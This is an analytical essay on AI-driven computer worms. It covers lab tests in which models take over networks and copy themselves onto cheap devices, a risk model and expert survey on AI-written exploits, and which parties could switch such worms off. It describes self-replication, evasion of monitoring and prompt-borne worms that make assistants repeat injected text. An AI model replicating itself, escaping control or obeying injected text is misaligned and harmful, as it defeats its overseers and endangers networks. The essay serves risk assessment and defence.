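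Vapor Panda is known to have got into fewer than one in twenty of its targets, while Huntress's count for ConnectWise is closer to one in three. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the Vapor Panda figure covers whole campaigns against separate organisations and Huntress could count only what it saw. But attackers who come through a trusted supplier can still be expected to succeed more often, and a worm that took over such a supplier could reach many networks that would have blocked a direct attack.

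Patching seems to be one of the less useful defences here. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the British agency found that the frameworks mostly targeted leaked or default credentials, badly protected interfaces between programs, and misconfigured infrastructure, rather than catalogued flaws. These are old problems, as the agency says, but no software maker can fix them with an update, so each organisation has to find its own.

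### Doubts about the laboratory results

Practitioners who are skeptical of the laboratory worms mostly object that researchers tested them on networks where nobody was watching for reused passwords or large transfers of model weights.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, has raised a similar objection about a more demanding test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls than its earlier test networks and no planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Haigh said the results do not show that AI "can reliably compromise any hardened organization today", or that a model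 could get past a capable security team.

His caution is fair, but the test counts against the stronger versions of this view. Someone could answer the Toronto result by saying that a well-run company wouldn't have had a planted flaw on every machine. Zero Energy had no planted flaws, and Haigh says it may be more secure than many real company networks. The models still found routes that its designers had not intended. So reducing the obvious weaknesses may not be enough against the best models, at least when no one is there to respond.

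There are two further reasons to be cautious about applying the Zero Energy result to worms. First, the models had their cyber safeguards switched off, and OpenAI hosts them, so a worm could not carry them along unless somebody stole the weights. Second, AISI was testing whether a model could take over one network, whereas a worm would have to install itself on each new machine and start again from there. The result is better evidence of what a future open-weight model might do than of what any worm released now could do.

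Haigh's advice after the test was still largely familiar, and he acknowledged that none of it was new. The deadlines were less familiar, as he wants organisations to identify and deal with vulnerabilities in connected systems "within hours, not days". He also wants them to take systems offline if they can't scan, patch or monitor them properly.

### Faster than the people responding

Many organisations fall far short of that standard, as WannaCry showed, and attackers already exploit some flaws within hours of disclosure. AI may shorten that interval further. When criminals began discussing another framework, HexStrike, in 2025, Check Point estimated that it could cut the time needed to exploit a set of new Citrix flaws from days or weeks to under ten minutes. SC Media's *HexStrike AI pentesting framework abused to exploit Citrix vulnerabilities* (2025) reports this figure as Check Point's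 assessment, not as the result of a timed test.

Defenders can also be slow to act after they detect an attack. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, notes that an alert can arrive in seconds, but the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour. The person who sees the alert often lacks the authority to stop a factory or a payment service, and a mistaken shutdown is expensive. An hour would have been too long in one ARTEX attack, which went from searching public code for passwords to stealing data from a Microsoft cloud vault in five minutes, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026).

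Noisy activity doesn't always trigger an alert, either. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes an intrusion that started from an unused cloud key and reached about ten cloud accounts over 44 hours before anyone detected it.

The laboratory worms were much slower than this. An hour's delay would allow Palisade's agents one or two more generations, and the Toronto worm was slower still. Against worms at that speed, an organisation that notices promptly and decides within the hour should be able to contain most of the damage on its own machines. A faster model would leave less time to respond, so an hour's delay would matter much more.

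The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found similar delays after a private briefing with more than 800 security chiefs, some of whose organisations had already suffered such attacks. It lists response teams built to handle one incident at a time, approval chains that need a human signature, and purchasing rules that prevent organisations from bringing in a new defence within two to four weeks. CISA advises organisations to decide in advance who may contain an attack, and to practise doing so.

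Roth would rather give attackers less to find. He argues that skilled human attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, so a small firm with an odd, neglected application was fairly safe. Agents make it practical to examine that application too. His remedy, "defensive minimalism", is to remove every service, plugin and supplier connection that the firm can't justify keeping. The advice is traditional, but his reason for it is close to the Toronto team's point that attacks tailored to an ordinary victim have become cheap. The two camps disagree more about whether existing controls can keep up than about the economics.

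### What evidence would settle it

The most useful experiment would release something like the Toronto worm in a closed laboratory, on networks that differ only in their defences. One network would have no controls, others would each have only one (patching, strong authentication, least privilege or segmentation), and the last would have all four and a security team on duty. Researchers should also run a conventional worm with a large stock of exploits on the same networks for comparison. If each copy of the AI worm made fewer than one new copy on average under controls that ordinary companies can afford, even with a better model and the ability to hide, that would be strong evidence that ordinary defence is enough. If this happened only with perfect patching or an instant response, the advice to rely on ordinary defence would be correct but of little use to most organisations.

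Real incidents could supply the rest, if agencies and companies published the right figures. CISA has not said how many incidents it handled. Microsoft says that most of Storm-0940's targeting failed, but Greig's *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (2026), which quotes the statement, gives no breakdown of the defences at the organisations that resisted the attacks. A useful study would compare organisations that the same attackers targeted in the same weeks, recording which controls each had, how far the attackers got, and how long it took to notice and disconnect them. If organisations with all five controls almost always kept the attackers to a single machine, that would support familiar defences much more strongly than a list of familiar techniques can.

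## The case for limiting access to the most capable models

Patching and strong passwords do little against an exploit for an unreported flaw in software that almost everyone runs. Halstead and Righetti argue that a shortage of such exploits is the main reason destructive worms are rare. Many people would release a worm if they could, and an AI model that wrote the exploit for them would remove the hardest part of the job, so Halstead and Righetti want AI companies to test whether their models can do this.

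The worms in this argument spread without carrying a model, so limits on access have to work while the attacker is still building the worm.

### The bottleneck

WannaCry and NotPetya used the exploit EternalBlue, which gave attackers full control of older Windows machines through their file-sharing service, without any action by the victim. Analysts at the US National Security Agency reportedly spent nearly a year finding the flaw and writing the code. About 400 million computers were vulnerable before Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April, WannaCry appeared on 12 May and NotPetya on 27 June. Halstead and Righetti say both attacks came within two months of the leak, but NotPetya came nearly two and a half months after it.

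The rest of the worm took less work than the exploit, EternalBlue. A payload like WannaCry's now sells for about $1,000 and the other software was free, so building the rest mainly took programmers' time. The two authors guess that it took 3 to 25 person-months. If one to five analysts worked on EternalBlue for a year, the exploit took 12 to 60 person-months. On these guesses, it was only two to four times as much work as everything else, although the agency's analysts were probably more skilled. The authors call this evidence weak.

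The history of worms supports them better. Tom Johansmeyer, who studies the cost of cyberattacks, has compiled a list that includes 17 major worms. Fifteen date from 1999 to 2008, and most of those spread by email without an elite exploit. ILOVEYOU, which infected about 50 million systems in 2000, may have taken only two person-weeks to write. Microsoft then introduced spam filters and regular updates, and the only worms on the list from after 2008 are the two that followed the leak.

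Elite exploits still seem to be scarce. Brokers who resell them to governments pay $1 million to $7 million for each one. In 2016, Google offered a first prize of $200,000 for a comparable way into Android phones and received no viable entries. Halstead and Righetti used Claude Opus 4.8 to sort through Google's list of zero-days that attackers had used. The search turned up about four elite exploits from 2020 to 2024 and five in 2025 alone, none attributable to a lone hacker. Nobody outside the project has checked this analysis.

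The leak also provides some evidence against the argument. After 14 April 2017, any hacker could get EternalBlue for free, but only states used it for a major destructive worm before most systems had the patch. So the other steps must have been hard enough to stop most people, at least within a few months. One unknown person did build a worm called EternalRocks from seven of the leaked tools in about a month, but it had no destructive payload and its creator shut it down after press coverage. The two authors reply that a model able to write elite exploits would probably be good at writing the rest of the worm too. That seems likely, since both are largely programming tasks, but if it is wrong, access to exploits alone would add much less risk.

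### Capability, willingness and damage

To estimate the risk, Halstead and Righetti divide attackers into five types, from hobbyists to the most capable states. Capability is the probability that attackers of one type could build a destructive worm within a year. Willingness is the probability that at least one of them would release it if they could. For each type *i*,

*p*ᵢ = capabilityᵢ × willingnessᵢ.

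The expected damage from the first major worm of the year is then

[1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅)] × damage.

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one type attacks. Adding the five probabilities would double-count years in which more than one type attacks. The model stops at the first worm because that attack could lead to better security or to imitators, and the authors had no good way to estimate either effect.

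Take professional hackers who work alone. The authors put their chance of developing an elite exploit at 0.1%, their chance of completing the rest of the worm at 8%, and the chance that at least one would be willing at 85%. Multiplying these gives

0.001 × 0.08 × 0.85 = 0.000068,

or about one attack in 15,000 years. Now suppose that AI raises the first figure to 25%, as in the scenario the authors put to their survey respondents. The result is

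0.25 × 0.08 × 0.85 = 0.017,

or about one attack in 59 years. The authors' rough bounds for the damage from a worm today are $10 billion and $150 billion. With those, the expected damage from this group rises from between $0.7 million and $10 million a year to between $170 million and $2.6 billion. The full model also allows for AI helping the other groups.

Halstead and Righetti assume for simplicity that all hackers of one type are equally capable, so they treat the 8% as the chance that the whole group can finish the worm, with a 92% chance that nobody in it can. Respondents estimated that there are between 10,000 and 100,000 such hackers. If 8% of individuals could finish the worm instead, even a group of 10,000 would include about 200 who could both develop the exploit and build the worm, and the risk would depend on how many of those 200 wanted to. Halstead and Righetti say that, in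 hindsight, a separate figure for the number of attackers might have been better.

The same multiplication for every type, using median estimates and assuming no further progress in AI, gives these annual probabilities of an attack:

| Type of attacker | Halstead and Righetti | Surveyed experts | Surveyed superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | About 0% | About 0% | About 0% |
| Lone professionals | 0.007% | About 0% | 0.03% |
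| Teams of about ten, such as criminal groups | 0.08% | 0.03% | 11% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 1.3% | 8.5% | 12% |
| The most capable states | 2.9% | 32% | 4.7% |
| At least one of them | 4.2% | 38% | 26% |

Superforecasters are people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Two such worms since 2009 work out to about 13% a year. The paper's total is a third of that rate and the experts' total is three times that rate, mostly because the experts think a leading state is much more likely to attack. Only four experts answered these questions, so one or two different answers could have changed their column considerably.

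These products only approximate the published results, which come from simulations that allow for uncertainty in each estimate. In the simulations, AI that met the survey's condition added roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first worm. The results have wide ranges, with the top of each between ten and a hundred times the bottom.

### What a worm could cost

The preferred estimate of NotPetya's cost is around $10 billion, based mainly on a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues. The study adds $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight companies to an estimated $7.3 billion lost by their customers, for a total of $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars. It leaves out Ukrainian companies, although Ukraine had about three-quarters of the infections, but it counts sales as lost even if a competitor made them. A cruder calculation, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim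 about the cost to his country, gives about $2.6 billion.

They estimate that WannaCry cost $1 billion to $4 billion. The upper figure assumes that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection. The lower figure comes from scaling up an estimate of £6 million for English hospitals. Britain's health department put the cost to the health service at £92 million, about fifteen times as much, so the range is quite uncertain.

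Both attacks could have been much worse. WannaCry had a kill switch, which a researcher triggered after seven hours, and NotPetya's developers designed it to stay within networks connected to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti use four methods to estimate what the attacks would have cost without these limits.

| Method | Estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry keeps doubling every 1.2 hours for another 2 to 13 hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion | Ignores the response, and assumes every infection costs the same |
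| The whole world loses the share of GDP that Ukraine reportedly lost to NotPetya, 0.5% | $408 billion | Relies on the minister's unverified claim |
| The world replaces 5% of its computers | $25 billion | Leaves out lost business |
| Scenarios from Lloyd's, the London insurance market, for a worm that arrives by email | $85 billion to $193 billion | Lloyd's does not fully explain its calculations |

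The third estimate appears to contain a mistake. It is based on two billion computers and a replacement cost of $500 each, so replacing 5% of them would cost $50 billion. Correcting the figure makes little difference to the paper's conclusion that a worst-case worm in 2017 could have caused about $100 billion in damage. The paper expresses doubt that a worm could do much more damage than that today, because Windows is harder to attack and monitoring software can often detect a machine that suddenly starts scanning its network.

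### The survey

Halstead and Righetti ran their pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people and paid participants an average of about $700 each. They chose experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts in cybersecurity or how AI affects it responded in July and August 2025. Thirteen superforecasters and four experts responded in a second wave in December 2025 and January 2026.

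Respondents had to imagine that a study at the end of 2025 had found "Elite Exploit Uplift". In this study, access to the best AI enables 25% of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone and full-time for three months, to develop elite exploits. Respondents also had to assume that anyone could download the models, which had no safeguards. The median answers from the first wave were as follows:

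| Estimate for 2026 | Group | Without the uplift | With the uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage | Experts | About 12% | 41% |
| | Superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all destructive worms | Experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| | Superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The forecast increases in damage may be more reliable than the forecast levels, and the paper largely supports this view. It describes even the baseline damage figures as implausible, because past worms averaged about $1 billion a year. The paper also calculates expected damage from the same respondents' estimates of the chance of a $10 billion worm, which gives $2.4 billion for the experts and $1 billion for the superforecasters. The two ways of questioning produced answers that differed by a factor of between six and ten.

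The increases aren't independent evidence either, because respondents first read a 16-page version of the report that argued for treating elite exploits as the bottleneck. That version left out the authors' own probabilities, but a reader who accepted the argument would naturally predict a large rise.

The experts also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. For every type of attacker, estimates of willingness ranged from close to 0% to more than 60%. Some experts gave states such as North Korea a 1–5% chance of being able to develop elite exploits, while several others put it above 50%. The survey had so few respondents that it is more useful for identifying disagreements than for resolving them.

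### Forecasts overtaken by Mythos

According to the report's summary, the median expert expects Elite Exploit Uplift in 2031 and the median superforecaster expects it in 2029. (A later chapter gives 2032 and 2030.) When respondents made these forecasts, the best models were good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. Because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, Halstead and Righetti now think the uplift may well arrive sooner than forecast.

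Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. In several hundred attempts, it produced two that worked, and only with some of the browser's protections removed. Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026, produced 181 for the same flaws. In another test, Mythos wrote demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch becoming available.

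Mythos also found a way to take full control of servers running the FreeBSD operating system without any action by a user. This comes close to an elite exploit, but too few machines run FreeBSD for it to reach the threshold of ten million systems. None of the exploits Anthropic described met every part of the definition.

These results warrant caution because they come from the developer and were produced by expert teams with very large computing budgets, whereas Elite Exploit Uplift concerns what moderately skilled people could do. The authors say only that they can't rule out that an unrestricted, downloadable model at the level of Mythos would meet the condition. The best test would be the study they asked respondents to imagine, with a comparison group of similar hackers without access to the model. If it succeeded, the researchers would have a collection of elite exploits to keep secure,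 which is presumably one reason to run it only with a software maker ready to issue patches.

### Safeguards or a head start

The survey compared the unrestricted release of a model's weights with two ways of limiting access. Under the first, the company hosts the model, trains it to refuse requests for exploits, and tries to block users who get around the refusals. The company's security is good enough to stop most lone hackers from stealing the weights, but it might not stop a state.

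The second option gives defenders a four-month head start. Four large software companies (Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Google) and three vetted groups of security researchers get the model without refusals, while everyone else gets a version with safeguards. After four months, the developer publishes the weights without safeguards.

The median expert and the median superforecaster thought both policies would reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm, but individual estimates varied widely. Respondents expected safeguards on hosted models to work mainly against less skilled attackers. Many worried that a more capable group would steal the weights, remove the safeguards and sell exploits as a service. Several doubted four months was long enough for defenders to deal with so much software, and some thought publishing the weights afterwards would undo much of the benefit.

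Stopping only the less skilled attackers may be more useful than it sounds. In the worked example, lone professionals go from posing almost no risk to posing a substantial one, and they are the attackers safeguards are most likely to stop. But safeguards would be less effective against the criminal teams and states that account for most of the risk in the superforecasters' answers.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos resembles the first half of the head-start policy. It withheld the model from the public and set up Project Glasswing to give vetted defenders access. According to CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, Anthropic offered $100 million in credits to more than 150 companies and the US government so they could find and patch flaws before a wider release. Unlike the policy in the survey, the project included no promise to publish the weights.

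Anthropic also publicly released Fable, a version of Mythos with strong cyber safeguards. It suspended Fable for all users after a US export-control directive in June, but 9to5Mac reported that Anthropic released an upgraded version, Fable 5.1, in September. OpenAI also builds cyber safeguards into its Astra models.

When only a few organisations have early access, the rest depend on them. CSIS points out that Anthropic has not published most of the flaws that Mythos found, and argues that withholding threat information leaves other important networks exposed. But publishing a flaw before a patch exists would also tell attackers where to look. Security researchers usually compromise by telling the software's maker first and publishing a few months later. A small company can then benefit from others' early access without using the model itself, if the maker fixes the flaw and the company installs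 the update.

### How much time a restriction buys

Open-weight models follow the best hosted ones by months, so restricting a hosted model may only delay when anyone can download a similar one. The Palisade results are tentative evidence of this. One open-weight model did better than Claude Opus 4.5 but much worse than Opus 4.6, though the setups differed. Even if one company holds back a model, another can still publish the weights of its own.

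Halstead and Righetti would answer that a delay can still be useful, because they expect the greatest danger soon after a new ability becomes available. AI can help defenders find flaws and write patches faster, but it has less effect on how quickly people install the patches. Halstead and Righetti think 90% of users of widely used software install a patch within two weeks to three months. If the delay is four months and installation takes three, defenders have one month to find the flaws and write the patches.

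Even then, many machines would remain open to attack. If 10% of the 400 million computers vulnerable to EternalBlue had gone unpatched, a worm would still have had 40 million targets, four times the threshold for an elite exploit. Each patch also gives attackers a clue to the flaw it fixes, as the Windows test with Mythos showed. A head start therefore helps most if the patches reach people quickly.

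A longer delay would also give software makers time to use AI to remove flaws before they release new versions. The authors expect this to start helping after about 6 to 12 months, as new versions replace old ones. If open-weight models catch up in less than six months, defenders could patch some existing software but would get little benefit from safer new versions.

The average gap between open-weight and hosted models is a poor guide to how far open-weight models trail in writing exploits. Opus 4.6 produced 2 working Firefox exploits, and Mythos, which appeared about two months later, produced 181. An open-weight model could be a few months behind on most tasks and much further behind on this one, or it could catch up in a similar jump. A more useful measure for this policy would be how long open-weight models take to match the restricted models, found by giving each new open-weight model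 the same exploit-writing tests.

### Worms that need neither a provider nor an elite exploit

Much of what Halstead and Righetti propose doesn't depend on stopping an AI-driven worm that is already spreading on local weights, which provider safeguards can't do. The attacker they describe needs AI only to write the worm's exploit, and if the best exploit-writing models are hosted, refusals and account checks can interfere at that point. Keeping the strongest weights private also limits the quality of the model that an AI-driven worm could carry.

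The Toronto experiment raises a more basic problem, because its worm relied on known flaws and poor security, not elite exploits. The authors accept that elite exploits may not be necessary. Their reviewers suggested that a destructive worm could combine many weaker exploits, rely on victims to take an action such as visiting a popular website, or change its own code after release. The authors left these possibilities out of their study but say that AI might make some of them practical before it can write elite exploits. A company that tested only for elite exploits could therefore declare a model safe that could already run a worm like Toronto's.

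The best reply is that a worm with an elite exploit can spread much faster than one without. WannaCry infected about 230,000 machines in seven hours, doubling roughly every 1.2 hours. The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half of its small network. Defenders could probably contain a worm that slow, but they would have hardly any time to react to one with an elite exploit for an unpatched flaw. So it makes sense to give elite exploits special attention, even if worms can do damage without them.

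Restrictions on new models would still do nothing about the Toronto kind, which runs on an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

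## Could it survive outside a laboratory, and could anyone switch it off?

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, but a worm that depends on one still needs hardware to run it on. The Toronto and Palisade experiments ran their models on graphics processors, which are expensive, so their owners usually monitor them. On 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman asked whether a worm could run on cheap household devices instead. They work in Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

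The researchers concluded that small models may be months away from spreading by themselves across household devices. Two separate sets of experiments support this claim. In the first, small models ran on cheap hardware and set themselves up on unfamiliar machines. In the second, a worm spread across a network, but a very large model running elsewhere directed it. No small model spread by itself across household devices in either set.

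### What the small models did

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which passes its results to the next. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), the researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and divided a model called Gemma4-26B-A4B among them, two layers to a box. They had to split it because each box had only 4 gigabytes of memory, and the model's roughly 26 billion weights would take up 13 gigabytes even at half a byte each. Each box had to hold only about a fifteenth of that, which fits easily.

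Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, where a token is a word or part of a word. An agent that needed 10,000 tokens to read some error messages and decide what to try next would take

10,000 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 25,600 seconds,

or about seven hours.

That speed was measured on one local network, where short delays helped considerably, according to Tom's Hardware. Few homes have 15 such boxes, so a real worm would usually have to link boxes in different homes. The slowdown may still be tolerable. If each of 15 trips across the internet added 50 milliseconds, a token would take 3.3 seconds instead of 2.6.

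Reliability looks like a bigger problem. If each box is switched on and connected 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are available only 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵). The worm could keep spare copies of each piece, but then it would need more boxes.

The researchers also tested whether a small model could get inference running on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion weights, managed it on eight of nine types, including Jetson Nano developer boards, Macs, Xeon servers and one of Google's AI chips. Whoever writes a conventional worm would have to prepare for each type in advance. Zhou and Freeman consider this ability to work out unfamiliar devices one of the main things AI would add to a worm.

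Most of those machines are far more powerful than a TV box. Anthropic estimated that, at the boxes' speed, setting up inference would take Qwen3.5-9B about 28 to 51 hours and the larger Gemma model 71 to 150 hours. If both ran at 0.39 tokens a second, Qwen would generate roughly 40,000 to 70,000 tokens in that time and Gemma 100,000 to 210,000. So the example of 10,000 tokens assumes far fewer than either model would need, and most of the delay comes from slow token generation.

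### What the large model did

The second experiment used eight virtual machines in Google's cloud, each imitating an Android device. The researchers started a worm on one of them. To succeed, it had to find another device, copy its files there, start a model and repeat the process from the new device. Using GLM-5.2, the worm reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other.

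GLM-5.2 was much too large for the imitation devices, so it ran on a separate server. It installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model about one-ninetieth its size, on each device. As Tom's Hardware points out, GLM-5.2 wasn't replicating itself. Switching off its server would have stopped the worm, so the experiment had the kind of control point that a weight-based replicator is supposed to lack.

No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it. The smaller models could ask a larger one for help, but they did not make meaningful use of that option.

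Critics made similar points within days. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports their objections that the experiments were simplified, that the controlling model ran elsewhere, and that the results do not show self-replication. All three are fair descriptions of the eight-device test. They are evidence against the idea that Anthropic built a working household worm, but Zhou and Freeman do not claim to have built one.

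The researchers also made the break-in trivial by letting the devices accept commands without a password. They therefore call the result an upper bound on real-world success. With only five trials, four successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to nearly 100%.

Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* reports that when copies inherited notes from earlier attempts, their success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as high as 84% in later ones. The 84% figure is from the best generation, so the usual improvement may have been smaller. Still, the result suggests that a worm could improve without any change to its model's weights, and notes are small enough to copy instantly.

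### Small enough or good enough

Zhou and Freeman describe the problem for such a worm as a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the least capable model that can complete the whole sequence, and the ceiling is the most capable model that the devices can run. The floor is currently above the ceiling, so the devices can't run a model capable of completing the sequence.

GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, so holding it in memory would require at least 250 boxes with 4 gigabytes of memory each, even if the boxes used none of that memory for anything else. Every token would then have to pass through all of them.

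Models with 30 billion weights or fewer can already do many of the individual steps, but they make mistakes when they have to do all the steps in a row. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it finishes without a mistake in 36% of attempts. At 99% per step, it does so in 82%. (This assumes that one mistake ruins the attempt, which isn't quite true of agents, since they can notice an error and try again.) A modest improvement in a small model could therefore make it succeed much more often.

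In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.6-27B, which is under the 30-billion mark, had already replicated itself five months before Anthropic's report, though on far better hardware and with a different harness and different targets. This suggests that small models on household devices are held back by more than limited skill. They would also have to work at less than half a token a second, on a machine that someone might unplug before they finished.

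### Testing "months away"

Zhou and Freeman forecast that if small models improve at their historical rate, they will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026, and small weight-based replicators "may be possible soon after". TechRadar merged the two predictions, reporting that self-replicating AI worms could become feasible by the end of the year.

The first part relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for general ability. The researchers measured how fast small models had been rising on the index and extended the trend until it reached GLM-5.2's score. This is a sensible way to forecast general ability, but skill at replication may not track it closely. Skill at writing exploits didn't rise smoothly, since Mythos jumped far ahead of Opus 4.6. A small model could reach GLM-5.2's score by getting better at mathematics and still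 be poor at installing software on an unfamiliar machine. It could also become good at replication before reaching that score, if its developer trained it heavily on system administration.

The threshold is also uncertain because it is based on one model that passed an easy test. If the devices had required a password or a real exploit, GLM-5.2 might have failed too, and the small models would have needed to improve more to pass.

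Anthropic warns, according to TechRadar, that newer security cameras and video-conferencing equipment come with chips designed to run small models. A worm on those devices would not need to split one model across 15 boxes, and its model would run faster. But the devices cost more than a $55 TV box, and some of their makers do issue security updates.

Nobody has yet published a run of the eight-device test in which a small model succeeds. The forecast's deadline is close, so someone could soon check its first part cheaply by repeating the test with the newest small models. The second part is much harder to check because it depends on what happens to the worm after it copies itself.

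### The steps that used to fail

In its 2025 RepliBench evaluation, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the models of the time were already good at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating the websites of companies that rent it out. They struggled to install themselves on it and keep their access. In one task they struggled with, "Recursive Replication", an agent had to deploy a copy of itself on another machine, and the copy then had to do the same.

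Installation has become much easier since then. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Qwen2.5-32B replicated itself in 70% of attempts when it had direct access to the target machine. Their own agents both broke in and made the copy. In Anthropic's test with nine types of hardware, a model with less than a third as many weights as Qwen2.5-32B did the set-up part.

The experiments don't show whether a worm could keep its access for a long time. The Toronto worm ran for a week and Palisade's longest chain for under three hours, and nobody was trying to remove either program. Anthropic's eight devices were virtual machines that no one restarted to fix everyday problems such as a frozen video. The institute warned that a model could pass all of RepliBench's separate tasks and still fail to replicate from end to end. The same caution applies to persistence, because a worm has to survive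 interruptions that a short test leaves out.

Hostile software has lasted on such devices before. Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked machines that take orders from an attacker), infected more than two million devices, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes. It briefly outranked Google in a chart of top websites, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. If a botnet that conspicuous could grow so large, a quieter program could probably stay on many of the same devices for some time.

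However, Kimwolf didn't have to run a language model on the TV boxes it infected. Its code was small, and the boxes could keep working more or less normally. A box that spends two days running a model to choose the malware's next step might become slow or hot enough for the owner to restart it or throw it away.

The makers of plenty of cheap devices never issue updates, so a worm cleared by a restart could come back through the same hole. Replacing the device may be the only real cure. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who teaches at Harvard and the University of Toronto, told Scripps News that the way to patch a home router is to "throw it away and buy a new one". That is true of these devices but too strong for routers in general, many of which do receive updates.

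### Speed against stealth

Anthropic expects a household replicator to double its number of copies in days. Tom's Hardware objects that this would be hopelessly slow, because infecting two million devices at 28 hours each would take about 6,300 "agent-years". The multiplication is right, but that figure adds together the time spent by every copy. The copies would work at the same time and grow in number, so the calendar time would be much shorter.

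The speed of spread depends heavily on how much work each new device needs. Suppose a group of 15 boxes runs one copy of the Gemma model and must capture 15 more boxes to run another. If each box takes 71 to 150 hours to set up from scratch, the number of groups doubles every 44 to 94 days. If all the boxes are alike and the first set-up works for the other 14, the number doubles every three to six days. Only the second case is consistent with Zhou and Freeman's "days". In that case, one group would need 17 doublings, or about 7 to 15 weeks, to reach two million devices. At WannaCry's early rate, 17 doublings would take about 20 hours.

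Ordinary worms also reuse a set-up, and at that stage the model has little left to decide. Tom's Hardware suggests a hybrid would make more sense, with conventional code for routine steps and a model for unexpected ones. This seems the most likely design if anyone builds such malware, since it avoids the worst delays. It would also leave more fixed code for defenders to recognise.

Capturing a fleet of devices would yield little computing power for the effort. Anthropic estimates that a fleet the size of Kimwolf could run about 133,000 copies of the Gemma model, with a combined computing power of about 40 Nvidia H100 chips. The stolen AI and cloud accounts in Mandiant's cases ran up bills of more than $100,000 a day. That would rent well over 40 H100s, since it comes to more than $100 per hour for each of 40 chips, well above the rental price. A criminal who only wanted computing power would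 do better to steal one good account than to capture two million TV boxes. The boxes would be useful mainly to someone who wanted a program that no company could shut down, or to a program that had no other computers to run on.

A faster worm would be easier to detect, because it would move its multi-gigabyte weights more often and the machines sharing a model would exchange more data. Sending less data would make the worm harder to detect but slow its spread, which is why TechRadar says the trade-off favours defenders.

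How much this helps defenders depends on whether anyone is monitoring the network. A company that does should notice a device that suddenly sends 13 gigabytes. At home, a streaming box downloads that much in a few evenings of television, and most people don't know what their box sends. Their internet provider could notice a pattern across thousands of customers if it looked for one. The machines that could run a worm's model quickly are mostly on monitored networks, and the model would run very slowly on the machines that nobody monitors.

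Slow spread helps defenders only if they use the time to remove infections. Anthropic's report cites the clean-up of Mirai, in which internet providers quarantined infected customers. Within 14 days, 92% of those customers' infections were gone, compared with 74% among customers who received no notification. The second figure is probably high because Mirai was stored only in a device's memory, so a restart erased it. A program that had saved gigabytes of weights to storage might survive a restart.

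These figures give a rough idea of how slow is slow enough. At a constant rate of removal, 92% in 14 days means that infections halve every 3.8 days. Without notification, they halve every 7.2 days. A worm shrinks if it takes longer to double than the clean-up takes to halve it:

| Doubling time without clean-up | With quarantine | Without notification |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Grows | Grows |
| 6 days | Shrinks | Grows |
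| 8 days | Shrinks | Shrinks |

The cutoff for a successful quarantine falls within the estimated range of three to six days, so quarantine might or might not work. The calculation favours the defenders because it assumes that every provider takes part and recognises infected customers immediately, and that cleaned devices stay clean. Even so, ordinary internet providers might be able to stop a slow replicator with existing technology, whereas they could not have stopped WannaCry at its peak.

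### Where somebody has a switch

Quarantine works one customer at a time. Some other forms of self-spreading malware depend on a service run by a single organisation, which can do much more with one decision.

| Form | What it depends on | Who can interrupt it | What is left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-borne worm | AI assistants that read and send messages | The company running the assistant or the message service | Copies of the text in mailboxes and agents' saved files |
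| Package worm | A public library of software | The library's operator | Installed copies and stolen passwords |
| API-based replicator | An account with an AI company | The AI company | The program's code, which needs a new account |
| Worm on local weights | The captured machines | No single organisation | Every machine that nobody has cleaned |

In their original form, prompt-borne worms are the easiest to interrupt. Morris II, from 2024, targeted email assistants that search stored messages before drafting a reply. When an assistant retrieved a stored message containing the worm's text, the text caused the model to repeat it in the reply, which carried it into the recipient's store. A company that runs the assistant for everybody can block the text, change the model or require approval before the assistant sends mail.

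ClawWorm would be harder to switch off because no single company runs all the agents it targets. It spread between agents on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers and connect to a model of their choice. The companies that supply the models and the agents' messaging services can each block part of the spread, but an agent's saved files are stored on its owner's computer.

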